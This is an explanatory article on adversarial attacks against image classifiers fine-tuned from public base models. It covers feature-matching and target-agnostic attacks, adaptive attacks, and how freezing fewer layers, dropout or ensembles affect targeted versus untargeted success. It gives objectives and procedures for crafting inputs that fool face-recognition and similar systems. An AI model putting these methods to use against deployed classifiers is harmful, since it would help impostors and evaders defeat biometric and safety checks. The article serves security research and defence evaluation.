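# Defending fine-tuned models against attacks built on their public base model: frozen layers, dropout and ensembles

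## Transfer learning and attacks built on a public base model

Transfer learning means building a new machine-learning model from an existing one. A company or laboratory trains a large neural network on a large dataset and publishes it, and other people adapt it to their own tasks with far less data and computing. The published network is the base model, and each adaptation is a fine-tuned model. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) give the example of InceptionV3, a Google image classifier that took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors with about 1.28 million labelled images. They then adapted a public face-recognition network to recognise 65 people, using ten photographs of each, and reached 93.47% accuracy. The same network trained on the same photographs from random weights did little better than guessing.

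Building on a public base model also helps attackers, because they can study most of the parts inside the resulting fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues showed that attackers can often use this knowledge to alter a photograph slightly so that the fine-tuned model identifies the person as somebody else, without access to that model's weights. Defenders have tried changing which layers they freeze, retrain or harden, adding randomness while the model predicts (dropout), and combining several models into an ensemble. To judge these defenses, we need to understand fairly exactly what the attack does, starting with how developers make a fine-tuned model.

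### From base model to fine-tuned model

An image classifier of this kind is a stack of N layers, each of which computes its outputs from the previous layer's outputs. The last layer, called the classifier, produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the model's prediction. The vector of outputs at a given layer is called the image's features at that layer, and later layers receive no other information about the image.

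To make a fine-tuned model, a developer copies the first N − 1 layers of an N-layer base model, including their weights, and replaces the final classification layer with a new one that has one output per new class. The developer then chooses a number K, freezes the weights of the first K layers, and trains the remaining N − K layers on the new dataset.

Variants of transfer learning differ in K, the number of the model's N layers that are frozen during training. Last-layer transfer (K = N − 1) trains only the new classifier and needs the least computation and data. Partial freezing uses a smaller K, and full fine-tuning (K = 0) trains every layer. No variant is best for every task. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a face-recognition model built from a face-recognition base reached 98.55% clean accuracy (accuracy on images that nobody has tampered with) with last-layer transfer,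 against 75.85% with full fine-tuning. A model that classified 102 kinds of flower, built from a base for general objects, reached only 43.63% with last-layer transfer, against 95.59% with full fine-tuning. Developers therefore usually have a reason for their choice of K that is unrelated to security.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) considers a classifier f and an input x with true label y, and calls an altered input x′ an adversarial example if it is close to x and f misclassifies it. An untargeted attack succeeds if f assigns x′ to any class other than y, while a targeted attack must make f output a specific class t that the attacker chose in advance.

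The perturbation budget is the largest change that the attacker may make to an input. Without it, the attacker could replace the photograph with one of another person. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker's goal is met. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a survey of more than a hundred attacks, compute it as the share of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies in any way; for a targeted attack, only the chosen class counts. In the 2018 experiments, the attackers started only from images that the model had classified correctly, so the model's ordinary mistakes do not inflate the success rates.

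The standard method for finding adversarial examples uses the model's own gradients. The attacker computes how the model's loss (its measure of error) would change with each pixel, changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings it back within the budget if it exceeds it, and repeats, perhaps a thousand times. This requires the model's weights. An attacker who lacks them can send the model many trial images and learn from its outputs, or can build the adversarial example on another model and hope that it also works on the target. The tendency of adversarial examples built on one model to work on others is called transferability.

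### What the attacker has

A threat model states what an attacker knows and may do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists what it should cover: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness at prediction time, and whether the attacker may query the model.

An attacker who works through a public base model knows much more about that model than about the fine-tuned one. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has the base model's architecture and weights. The attacker has neither the fine-tuned model's weights nor its training data, and can send it very few images, possibly just the one meant to fool it. Wang and colleagues initially assume the attacker also knows which base model the developer used and how many layers stayed frozen.

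In 2018 the tutorials of the big machine-learning services revealed most of what that last assumption requires, and Wang and colleagues also found a way to test whether a fine-tuned model came from a given base model. In a model made by last-layer transfer, the scores for an image x are W·T(x) + b, where T(x) is the vector of features from the frozen layers and W and b are the weights and biases of the new classifier. The attacker uses a candidate base model to craft an image whose features are all close to zero. If the fine-tuned model does come from that base, its scores for the image are close to b, and in the models they examined the entries of b were nearly equal. They measured the evenness of the scores with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1. Across seven candidate base models, it stayed below 0.06 when the candidate was the right one and above 0.44 when it was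 not. The test works only on last-layer transfer and needs the scores for all classes, so an attacker can't use it on a service that returns only the winning label.

They then tried the whole sequence on a five-class flower model they had built by following Google's tutorial. The test identified the base model, and the targeted attack succeeded 96.5% of the time.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, call this threat model "grey-box" because it falls between full access and none. *One Leak Away* (2025) extends it to language models, where some commercial services publicly name the open model they fine-tuned.

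### The feature-matching attack

The attacker starts with two images. The source image xₛ is the one to disguise. The target image xₜ is an ordinary picture from the class that the attacker wants the model to output. The attacker runs the target image through the base model as far as layer K and records its features, T(xₜ). What remains is a search for an altered source image x′ whose features come as close as possible to those, within the perturbation budget P:

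minimise ‖T(x′) − T(xₜ)‖ subject to d(x′, xₛ) < P

The bars stand for the straight-line (L2) distance between the two feature vectors, and d measures how much the picture has changed. Wang and colleagues used DSSIM for d because it is built to track what people notice. It compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and is 0 when they are identical. They also tried plain pixel distance, but at a similar success rate it left tattoo-like marks on the faces.

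A hard limit is awkward for an optimiser that works by small steps, so they solved a penalty form of the problem instead:

minimise ‖T(x′) − T(xₜ)‖ + λ · max(d(x′, xₛ) − P, 0)²

While the image is within the budget, the second term is zero and the loss depends only on the feature match. Once the image exceeds the budget, this term grows with the square of the excess, scaled by the constant λ. If λ is large enough, the solution stays at or very near the limit. The procedure never uses the fine-tuned model, and its 2,000 optimisation steps took about two minutes per pair of images on a single graphics card.

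The attack still works because the frozen layers are exact copies, so they compute the same function T in both models. The fine-tuned model is g(T(x)), where g is everything above layer K. If T(x′) equals T(xₜ), then g(T(x′)) equals g(T(xₜ)) for any g. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the new classifier or its training data, and further training of the layers above K doesn't change this. The argument also holds for networks with connections that skip over layers, such as ResNet50, if the network is split between blocks of layers. An exact match guarantees only that the model gives the same answer for x′ as for the target image, which is the class the attacker wanted only if the model classifies the target image correctly.

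In practice, the budget is too small for the attacker to match the target's features exactly. For last-layer transfer, where g is a single linear layer, it is easy to calculate how much mismatch the attack can tolerate. Suppose the target's class leads some rival class by a margin m on the target image, and let w be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The target's class still scores higher than that rival on the altered image if the feature mismatch is smaller than m/‖w‖. Wide margins between classes, which developers normally want, therefore allow a less precise attack to succeed. There is no such simple bound when several layers above K are retrained, and if training has altered layer K itself, the attacker is matching the wrong features. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on how many layers the developer froze.

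### The face-recognition case

The clearest demonstration is the 98.55% face model, which was built on VGG-Face, a public 16-layer network trained to recognise 2,622 people from 2.6 million images. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it by last-layer transfer to recognise 65 other people, using 90 training photographs of each. They removed 18 celebrities from the new dataset because VGG-Face had already been trained to recognise them, so the two tasks had no people in common.

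The researchers attacked layer 15, the last frozen layer, with a DSSIM budget of 0.003. They tested the targeted attack on 1,000 random pairs of source and target images, and the model classified 92.6% of the altered photographs as the target person. Because the pairs were random, the source and target often differed in sex, lighting or hair colour. An attacker who could choose a source resembling the target would presumably do better. The untargeted attack used the same method but tried five candidate targets per source, kept the one with the closest feature match, and succeeded every time. The researchers inspected the images themselves and judged the alterations invisible. This is a weaker check than a study with outside viewers, though the budget is small by the standards of the time.

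An ordinary attack on the base model is far less effective than a feature-matching attack. Wang and colleagues used one of the strongest gradient attacks then available against the base model's final output, then passed the resulting images to the fine-tuned models. Under 0.3% of the images caused a misclassification on any of the four tasks they tried. (They could run only the untargeted version, because the base model and the fine-tuned model have different classes.) They explain that such an attack pushes an image across a boundary drawn by the base model's classifier, which the developer has discarded. A feature-matching attack targets the layers that the developer kept, so the low figure does not show that a fine-tuned model is safe from attacks built on its base model.

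These image classifiers date from 2018, but newer models have the same weakness. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) also match features, but they train a single network to turn any photograph into one whose features match those of a fixed target image. This avoids solving a new optimisation for each image, and the attacker doesn't need to know what task the fine-tuned model will perform. On ten small base models, mostly trained without human labels and then kept frozen, average targeted success ranged from 61% to almost 100%, depending on which datasets the attacker and the developer used. On CLIP, a larger, widely used model that links images with text, it was above 97% in eight of nine combinations of datasets and 68% in the ninth. They present this as the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders (base models without a classifier), which overlooks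 the 2018 work, but the CLIP result is probably the best evidence that feature matching still works on the kind of base model people use now.

Arakelyan and colleagues tested the untargeted case more broadly, with 352 models made from 21 public base models. Their attack uses no target image and pushes the features of the altered image away from those of the original. Using only the base model, it succeeded nearly as often as an attack with full access to the fine-tuned model. They also report that it beats an attack that works by querying the model, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison with full access, because they allowed the query attack only ten queries per image and say such methods usually need at least a thousand.

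### Adaptive attacks

A defence that stops the attack above must also hold against modified versions of it, because an attacker who learns of the defence will change the method. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has fully specified the defence, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. They consider attempting such an attack a necessary part of proposing any defence.

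Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and circumvented seven. One of them, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. This is a step function, so it gives an attacker no useful gradient. The inventors' own attack left the defended model with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues computed gradients through a smooth approximation of the steps, and accuracy fell to 1% with about half the perturbation budget. The encoding had obstructed one way of searching for adversarial examples but had not removed them.

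Two years later nearly every new defence came with some kind of adaptive test, but Tramèr and colleagues still substantially lowered the claimed accuracy of all thirteen defences they selected. In many cases the inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Feature matching helped to get past defences that try to detect adversarial examples. If the altered image has the internal features of a genuine image from another class, a detector that inspects those features has little evidence of the alteration. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks and that each defence needs its own.

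All thirteen of those defences claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. An attacker who has only the base model is weaker. Such an attacker can adapt to the defence by knowing, for example, that the developer used dropout or retrained certain layers, but doesn't have the resulting weights. A defence that would fail under full access might therefore still help against this attacker. But the success rate of an attack that ignores the defence is only a lower bound on what a better-informed attacker could achieve.

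## Targeted and untargeted attacks, and why stopping one need not stop the other

An attacker who wants to log in as a particular person needs the model to give one specific wrong answer, while one who only wants to avoid recognition can use any wrong answer. A defence can stop the first, targeted kind of attack and do almost nothing against the second, untargeted kind, so a success rate means little until we know which kind it measures.

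For an input x that the model f classified correctly as y, a targeted attack succeeds if f(x′) = t and an untargeted attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y. Since t is never y, every altered image that meets the targeted criterion also meets the untargeted one, so the untargeted success rate is at least as high as the targeted rate on the same altered images. If the model's predictions are randomized, this holds on every run and therefore on average. The difference between the two rates is the share of altered images that the model assigns to a class other than y or t.

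Suppose the model assigns a share T of the altered images to the target class, a share O to other wrong classes, and a share R to the true class, with T + O + R = 1. Targeted success is T, and untargeted success is T + O, which equals 1 − R. A defence therefore reduces untargeted success only by as much as it increases R. If it only moves images from the target class to other wrong classes, targeted success falls but untargeted success does not change.

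Researchers often craft separate images for targeted and untargeted attacks, so a poor untargeted attack can score lower than a good targeted one. That would be a fault in the untargeted attack, because an attacker who accepts any wrong answer can always run a targeted attack instead. The untargeted attack that Wang and colleagues built in 2018 works this way. They note that the model may put the altered image in a class that none of the target images belongs to, which still counts as a success for this attacker.

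### The argument in premises

The case for expecting a gap between the two rates after a defence runs as follows.

1. A targeted feature-matching attack succeeds because the altered image's features lie in the region that the fine-tuned model assigns to the target class.
2. The defence changes the model's features or its class boundaries, so the altered image no longer lies in that region.
3. With more than two classes, an image outside the target's region may lie in the true class's region or in that of any other class.
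4. The attack has moved the image's features far from those of its true class, and the defence does not move them back.

So the targeted attack fails, and the untargeted attack still succeeds.

The argument fails when there are only two classes, because an image that leaves the target's region must enter the true class's region. With more classes, the argument depends mostly on the claim that the image is far from its true class and stays there. That claim is empirical and can be false for a particular attack or defence.

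### A worked example

Suppose the features have two dimensions and the classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. The true class has its centre at (0, 0), the target at (10, 0), and two other classes at (10, 8) and (10, −8). The attack has moved the input to (8, 0). This point is 2 units from the target's centre, 8 from the true class's centre and about 8.2 from each of the others, so the model outputs the target.

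If a defence now shifts the input to (8, 5), the input is 5.4 units from the target's centre and 3.6 from the centre at (10, 8), so the model outputs this third class. The targeted attack has failed, but the answer is still wrong, and the input is farther from its true class than before (9.4 units instead of 8).

To find the shifts that restore the right answer, take a general point (a, b). It is closer to the true centre than to the target's centre if a < 5. It is closer to the true centre than to (10, 8) if a² + b² < (a − 10)² + (b − 8)², which simplifies to 5a + 4b < 41. The class at (10, −8) gives the mirror image, 5a − 4b < 41. A shift of (u, v) from the attacked input gives a = 8 + u and b = v, so the model returns to the right answer only if

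u < −3 and 5u + 4|v| < 1.

The input has to move more than 3 units back towards the true class, and farther if it also moves more than 4 units sideways. For example, it has to move back more than 3.8 units if it moves 5 units sideways, and more than 6.2 if it moves 8. Moving only sideways never works.

A defence that disturbs the features without knowing the true class might be closer to a shift in a random direction. For a shift of length 5, 29.5% of directions leave the input in the target class, 41.0% put it in a third class and 29.5% restore the true class. Targeted success therefore falls from 100% to 29.5%, but untargeted success falls only to 70.5%. Doubling the length to 10 cuts targeted success to 13.1%, while untargeted success rises slightly to 71.0%. No length brings untargeted success below 70.5%. The percentages depend on where the centres lie, so they can't be used to predict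 results for real models, but they show that a stronger disturbance can keep lowering targeted success without restoring the true class more often.

The gap between targeted and untargeted success disappears if the attack has pushed the input only just over the boundary, say to (5.5, 0). A random shift of length 2 then restores the true class in 42% of directions and never reaches a third class, which would take at least 4 units of sideways movement. Both success rates therefore fall to 58%.

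Real attacks differ in the same way. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that changes with an average root mean square below 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale fooled the network they were built on but transferred poorly to others. They needed changes of about 23 to fool other networks reliably. A feature-matching attack uses all the change it is allowed to approach the target, so its images should usually lie well past the boundary. A small limit can still leave some of them close to it, and a defence may well restore the correct label for those.

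### How the two goals transfer between models

Attacks that transfer from one undefended model to another provide a rough test of the argument, because the second model, like a defended fine-tuned model, computes somewhat different features from those the attacker worked with.

Liu and colleagues ran the first large comparison. They used five networks trained on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and 100 images that all five classified correctly. When they built untargeted examples on one network, the other networks misclassified 61% to 95% of them, but the other networks gave the target label for at most 4% of targeted examples with about the same amount of change.

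Their test on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, is more relevant here because it measures untargeted and targeted success on the same images. When they sent it targeted examples built on one public network, Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of them, but labels close to the target for only 2%. For examples built on four networks together, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai used its own set of labels, so the researchers had to judge by eye which answers counted as close, but a few doubtful cases wouldn't explain a gap that wide.

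Liu and colleagues also plotted the classes along two-dimensional slices through the space of images. The boundary around the true class was in nearly the same place in all five networks. Farther out, the networks assigned different labels to the same points, even when they shared an architecture. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, likewise explains that an input well outside its true class's region in one model will very probably be outside it in another, but models arrange the wrong classes differently, so an attacker can't count on getting a chosen wrong label. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one team's targeted images in a 2017 contest typically made other classifiers output a wrong label that was not the target, while its untargeted images fooled many undefended public networks about 90% of the time or more.

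Later work complicates this explanation. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) separates cases in which a second model makes the same mistake as the first from cases in which it makes a different one. On three ten-class datasets, most of the fooled predictions were the same mistake. But with a one-step targeted attack on one of the datasets, different mistakes made up around 20% of cases, even between two models with the same architecture and initial weights. Larger perturbations produced more of the same mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones.

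Their explanation is that an altered image of a cat may contain faint patterns typical of dogs and others typical of frogs, and that two models weigh these patterns differently. If so, a defence that changes the model only a little may leave many images in the target class, and both attacks will keep working. The small number of classes probably matters too, since ten classes leave far fewer other wrong answers than 1,000 do.

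The gap also depends on how much effort the attacker puts into the targeted attack. Liu and colleagues raised targeted success on a fifth network from almost nothing to between 11% and 46% by building examples on four networks at once. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that targeted attacks transfer better when the source model is slightly resistant to adversarial examples. Attacks on such a model shift many features, so they rely less on a few fragile ones that another model may not have.

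In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues ran the same attack methods in targeted and untargeted form on 1,000 images. They built all the examples on one ResNet-50 and tested them on 13 models, including that ResNet-50 and five defended models. The table gives attack success rates for five of the methods. DiffPure, one of the defences, uses an image-generating model to clean each input before classification.

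| Method | Untargeted, all 13 models | Targeted, all 13 models | Untargeted, DiffPure | Targeted, DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM | 73.0% | 17.6% | 43.6% | 0.3% |
| DeCoWA | 74.4% | 23.8% | 41.3% | 0.1% |
| BSR | 74.0% | 23.6% | 32.4% | 0.1% |
| L2T | 76.4% | 56.6% | 42.1% | 2.9% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 37.7% | 88.9% | 39.1% |

Against DiffPure, four of the five methods almost never produced the target but still caused errors on a third or more of the images, even though the targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for 10. A basic gradient attack caused errors on only 8.7%, so the model's ordinary mistakes can explain few of these errors. Ordinary mistakes may explain many more of the errors made by another defence in the survey, a model trained on adversarial examples, because even the weakest attacks "succeeded" against it about 40% of the time. OPS, a newer attack, reached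 the target on 39.1% of images despite DiffPure, so a defence that stops older targeted attacks may not stop newer ones.

All these attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, which is a large limit. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a large change can cause errors just by degrading the image, and recommends 4/255 as the main test of untargeted transfer. It also recommends scoring attacks on images that the model classified correctly beforehand. At 4/255, most of the attacks it tested had targeted success rates close to zero.

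Untargeted transfer is not always easy, though. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studies models that classify images as real or fake, and with only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. Averaged over all source models, its two attacks succeeded only 7.21% and 19.52% of the time. When an oracle could choose among the sources, the median success rate was above 96% for both. For the attack that transferred better on average, success was most strongly associated with shared pre-training and training data. An attacker who knows a fine-tuned model's base model already has a source that shares its pre-training, so averages over unrelated models probably understate the risk.

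### Attacks that need no target image

The argument so far assumes that an attack depends on matching a target image, and that the defence can break this match. Two attacks use no target image, so the first half of the argument does not apply to them.

*A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) considers an attacker who wants to pass a face-recognition check but has no photograph of anyone the system accepts. The attacker knows only the base model. The crafted image can look like anything, so there is no perturbation budget, and the attacker can start from a blank picture.

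The method drives one neuron in the last frozen layer to a very high value and keeps the others at or below zero. If F(x)ᵢ is the output of neuron i, the attacker minimises

γ(F(x)ᵢ − 1000)² + β Σ max(F(x)ₗ, 0)²,

where the sum runs over all the other neurons l, and γ and β are constants that set the weight of the two parts. Negative outputs carry no penalty because the network turns them into zeros anyway.

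This works because the new classifier is linear. If only neuron i is active, with value a, the score of class k is a·Wₖᵢ + bₖ, where W and b are the classifier's weights and biases. For a large enough a, the class with the largest weight from that neuron gets the highest score. Its lead grows in proportion to a, and the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, turns a large lead into near-certainty. The attacker doesn't know which class each neuron will produce, but can try the neurons one by one. The same set of images works on any model with the same frozen layers.

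Rezaei and Liu tested the attack on VGG-Face with a new classifier for five people. On average, 87.82% of the crafted images were classified as one of the five with over 99% confidence, compared with 12.60% of random photographs of strangers. Reaching each of the five at least once took about 48 attempts on average. It would have taken about 13 if the images had been spread evenly over the five people, so some were evidently much harder to reach than others. An attacker who will accept any identity therefore usually succeeds on the first attempt, but may need many attempts to reach a particular person.

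Adding more trainable layers above the frozen ones widened this difference. With one, two and three new layers, the share of images that produced some identity was 87.82%, 86.45% and 85.67%, while clean accuracy fell from 99.12% to 98.24% and 95.46%. The average number of attempts needed to reach everybody rose from 48 to 52 and then 257, though the last average is imprecise because the standard deviation between runs was 387. The added layers apparently made particular people harder to reach but hardly changed the chance of reaching somebody.

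The attack's weakness is that its features look nothing like those of a face. In genuine photographs the most active neuron averaged about 24 and never exceeded 47, whereas the attack's target is 1,000. When Rezaei and Liu crafted images with a maximum of 50, the attack almost never worked, so an upper limit on activation could block it, though they warn that the limit might also reject genuine users. When they replaced the classifier with one that models the distribution of each class's features, it rejected every crafted image but accepted 7.38% of random strangers. Neither check would obviously stop a feature-matching attack, which imitates the features of a genuine photograph.

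*Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack on ordinary photographs by someone who doesn't know the fine-tuned model's classes or even how many there are. The attacker runs the photograph through the base model with its original classifier and picks one of the highest-ranked classes. A standard gradient attack then pushes the image towards that class while keeping the change small. The fine-tuned model may have no matching class, so the attack is targeted on the base model but untargeted on the fine-tuned one. The attacker hopes only that moving the image's features towards some other class will cause the fine-tuned model to make a mistake.

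The test used a ResNet with all its convolutional layers frozen and a new classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The attack, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255, raised the error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so about half the increase required no knowledge of the base model. Of the images the model had classified correctly, the attack caused it to misclassify at least 57%, and the noise at least 29%. Attacks aimed at the base model's more likely classes transferred better than those aimed at unlikely ones.

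This result seems to conflict with the 2018 finding that an ordinary attack on the base model's output fooled fine-tuned models less than 0.3% of the time. But the tasks and attacks differed, and the CIFAR-10 model was unusually easy to attack, since random noise doubled its error rate. The CIFAR-10 result shows that an attack through the discarded classifier can work, but it is weak evidence that such an attack would work well on a more robust model.

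### When a defence is worth its cost

A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs in exchange for fewer on attacked ones. Whether it is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. The break-even attack share is the fraction of attacked inputs above which the defence reduces the total number of mistakes.

Let clean accuracy be c₀ before the defence and c₁ after it. Let untargeted success be s₀ before and s₁ after, measured on inputs that the undefended model classified correctly when clean. If attackers alter a share p of all inputs, the overall accuracy of each model is

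undefended: (1 − p)c₀ + p·c₀(1 − s₀)

defended: (1 − p)c₁ + p·c₀(1 − s₁)

Both lines have c₀ in the second term because s₀ and s₁ refer to the same inputs, those that the undefended model got right. The two accuracies are equal when (1 − p)(c₀ − c₁) = p·c₀(s₀ − s₁). Solving for p gives the break-even share:

p = (c₀ − c₁) / ((c₀ − c₁) + c₀(s₀ − s₁))

Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy from 98% to 95% and untargeted success from 100% to 70.5%, as in the example with random shifts. The break-even share is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.98 × 0.295), or about 9.4%. Using the targeted rates from that example (100% and 29.5%) would give about 4.2%. That would make the defence look far better than it is, because it would count every image that moved to a third class as a right answer.

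The formula assumes that c₁ is below c₀ and s₁ is below s₀. If the defence doesn't lower accuracy, any reduction in attack success is a gain, and if it lowers accuracy without reducing attack success, no share of attacks can justify it. The formula also assumes that attackers alter a representative sample of inputs, that both models get an attacked input wrong if the undefended model got the clean version wrong, and that the share of attacks doesn't change in response to the defence. The value of s₁ should be measured with an adaptive attack, because a weaker attack makes both s₁ and the break-even share too low.

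The assumption most likely to fail is that all mistakes are equally harmful. Letting an intruder through a door is usually worse than asking an employee to try again. If a successful attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, c₀(s₀ − s₁) in the denominator becomes k·c₀(s₀ − s₁). With k = 10, the break-even share in the example falls from 9.4% to about 1%. That is still a lot of attacks for most systems, so a defence that lowers clean accuracy by three points is worthwhile only if it prevents a very harmful kind of mistake or reduces untargeted success by much more.

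## Frozen layers and how much fine-tuning protects

The feature-matching attack works because a fine-tuned model contains exact copies of the base model's layers, so a developer might try to stop it by freezing fewer of them. In 2018, Wang and colleagues gathered the first evidence on whether this works. Besides the face model, they attacked models that recognised irises, traffic signs and flowers. For each task, they had tried different numbers of frozen layers and kept the model with the highest clean accuracy, so the four models ranged from almost entirely frozen to fully fine-tuned.

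| Task | Base model | Frozen layers | Budget (DSSIM) | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 65 people | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises, 1,000 people | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, 43 types | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 0.01 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers, 102 kinds | ResNet50 | 0 of 50 | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

As more layers are fine-tuned, the success rate of targeted attacks falls much sooner than that of untargeted attacks, which only need to cause a wrong answer. With ten of sixteen layers frozen, fewer than half of the targeted attacks on the traffic-sign model reached the chosen class, but fewer than 5% of the images in the untargeted attack kept their correct label. Only the fully fine-tuned flower model was much more resistant to both, and untargeted attacks on it still succeeded more than a third of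 the time.

Besides the number of frozen layers, the rows differ in task, base model, number of classes and perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues also give the traffic-sign budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another for the same success rates. But they built a second flower model on the same 102 kinds of flower, using last-layer transfer from VGG16. With the same budget as in the table, the attack on it succeeded 99.4% of the time. The two flower models have different base models, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in success rates.

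### Why the last frozen layer is the best one to attack

An attacker who copies the target image's features has to choose a layer at which to copy them. Let Tⱼ(x) be the features of image x at layer j of the base model, and Sⱼ(x) its features at the same layer of the fine-tuned model. Call the difference the drift, dⱼ(x) = Sⱼ(x) − Tⱼ(x). The attacker makes the altered image x′ resemble the target image xₜ in the base model, but what counts is how closely they resemble each other in the fine-tuned model. There the mismatch is

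Sⱼ(x′) − Sⱼ(xₜ) = [Tⱼ(x′) − Tⱼ(xₜ)] + [dⱼ(x′) − dⱼ(xₜ)]

The attacker can shrink the first bracket but can't control the second, which depends on weights that only the developer has. At a frozen layer, the drift is zero for every image, so the second bracket is zero.

The first bracket is harder to shrink at early layers. Those layers respond to simple features such as lines and edges, so the altered image would have to reproduce much of the target's visible detail to match the target there, which would exceed the budget. Deeper layers discard most of that detail, so the attacker wants the deepest layer without drift, which is the last frozen one.

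The measurements fit this explanation. The attack worked best at layer 15 on the face and iris models, which both had 15 frozen layers. At layers 13 to 15, targeted success stayed above 88.4% for faces and was about 96% for irises, but at layer 10 and below it fell to 1.2% for faces and under 40% for irises. On the traffic-sign model, which had ten frozen layers, success peaked at layer 10 and fell at earlier and later layers. On the flower model, success was low at every layer because none was an exact copy of the public model's layer.

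These results also suggest how many layers a developer would have to unfreeze. An attacker who matched the face model's features at layer 13 still succeeded most of the time, even though the image then passed through two more layers before reaching the classifier. Retraining only those two layers would probably not help much, because the altered image's features would still resemble the target's when they entered those layers. Retraining everything above layer 10 would force the attacker to match features at layer 10, where the attack hardly worked on faces.

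The iris model was an exception for untargeted attacks, which succeeded nearly 100% of the time whichever layer the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the model being so sensitive to noise that almost any disturbance of the image caused a mistake, even when the features matched poorly.

An attacker who doesn't know how many layers stayed frozen can start at the deepest layer and work backwards, testing a few images at each layer to find where the success rate peaks. This takes more than the single query that Wang and colleagues otherwise allow. Their test for identifying the base model also fails once the developer has retrained some layers (the Gini coefficient never fell below 0.839 on the traffic-sign and flower models), but the attacker could still guess the base model from the short list of popular ones.

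### What unfreezing costs

Full fine-tuning lowered the face model's clean accuracy by more than 22 points, but freezing 14 layers instead of 15 lowered it by only about half a point. Those models were trained on 90 photographs per person. With 50 per person, last-layer transfer still reached 97.69% accuracy, but freezing only the first 13 layers gave 19.1%.

That last exchange isn't worth making at any plausible rate of attack. Suppose the attack always succeeded against the last-layer model and had no effect on the other one, which would then be right 19.1% of the time on both altered and unaltered inputs. Last-layer transfer would still produce fewer mistakes unless attackers altered more than 80% of all inputs.

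The drop is so steep that poor training settings may explain part of it. Wang and colleagues report it in passing and don't describe how they trained that model. The result shows that unfreezing layers can badly hurt performance when there is little data, but it is a poor guide to how much performance a careful developer would lose.

On other tasks, unfreezing layers doesn't reduce accuracy. The traffic-sign model had about 39,000 training images and a task unlike that of its base model, which sorts photographs of everyday objects. Last-layer transfer reached only 62.51% on it, compared with 96.16% when ten layers stayed frozen and 94.39% when none did. Any developer of such a model would retrain many layers for accuracy and get some protection as a by-product. Developers with few images and a task close to the base model's need the protection most, but they also lose the most accuracy by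 unfreezing layers. Face recognition often fits this description, and attackers there have an obvious reason to want one particular wrong answer.

### Fully fine-tuned models that barely changed

Full fine-tuning allows every layer to change, but it may leave them all largely unchanged. Wang and colleagues followed a tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, to train a ResNet18 network to tell ants from bees. They trained one version by last-layer transfer and another by full fine-tuning. With a DSSIM budget of 0.001, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time against the last-layer version and 87.4% against the fully fine-tuned one.

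Their explanation is that the tutorial trains for only 25 passes through the data and changes the weights very little at each step (it uses a learning rate of 0.001). The fully fine-tuned model therefore stays close to its base. In the terms used above, no layer is exactly frozen, but the drift is so small that the attacker can treat them all as if they were. The case matters more than its small size suggests, because it is the only comparison in the 2018 work that keeps the task, the base model and the budget fixed and varies only the frozen layers. (With only two classes, it tells us nothing about the gap between targeted and untargeted success.)

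In the equation, the mismatch depends on the difference between the altered image's drift and the target image's drift. If fine-tuning shifted every image's features by the same amount in the same direction, the two drifts would cancel and the attack would work as well as before, however far the features had moved. Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes only for correct classification, which doesn't require the drift to be large or uneven, but Wang and colleagues also tried a form of retraining that deliberately pushes the features away from the base model's.

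Lei and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026. They took six small base models trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned every layer of each to classify STL10, another ten-class image dataset. They then ran their targeted attack on the fine-tuned models using only the base models, training the attack on each of three image sets. Average targeted success ranged from 84.26% to 100%, and five of the six averages were above 99%.

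The exception was a base model trained with a method called ReSSL. When the attacker trained the attack on CIFAR-10 images, fine-tuning reduced targeted success for this model from 98.93% to 70.65%, which is still too high for a developer to rely on fine-tuning as protection.

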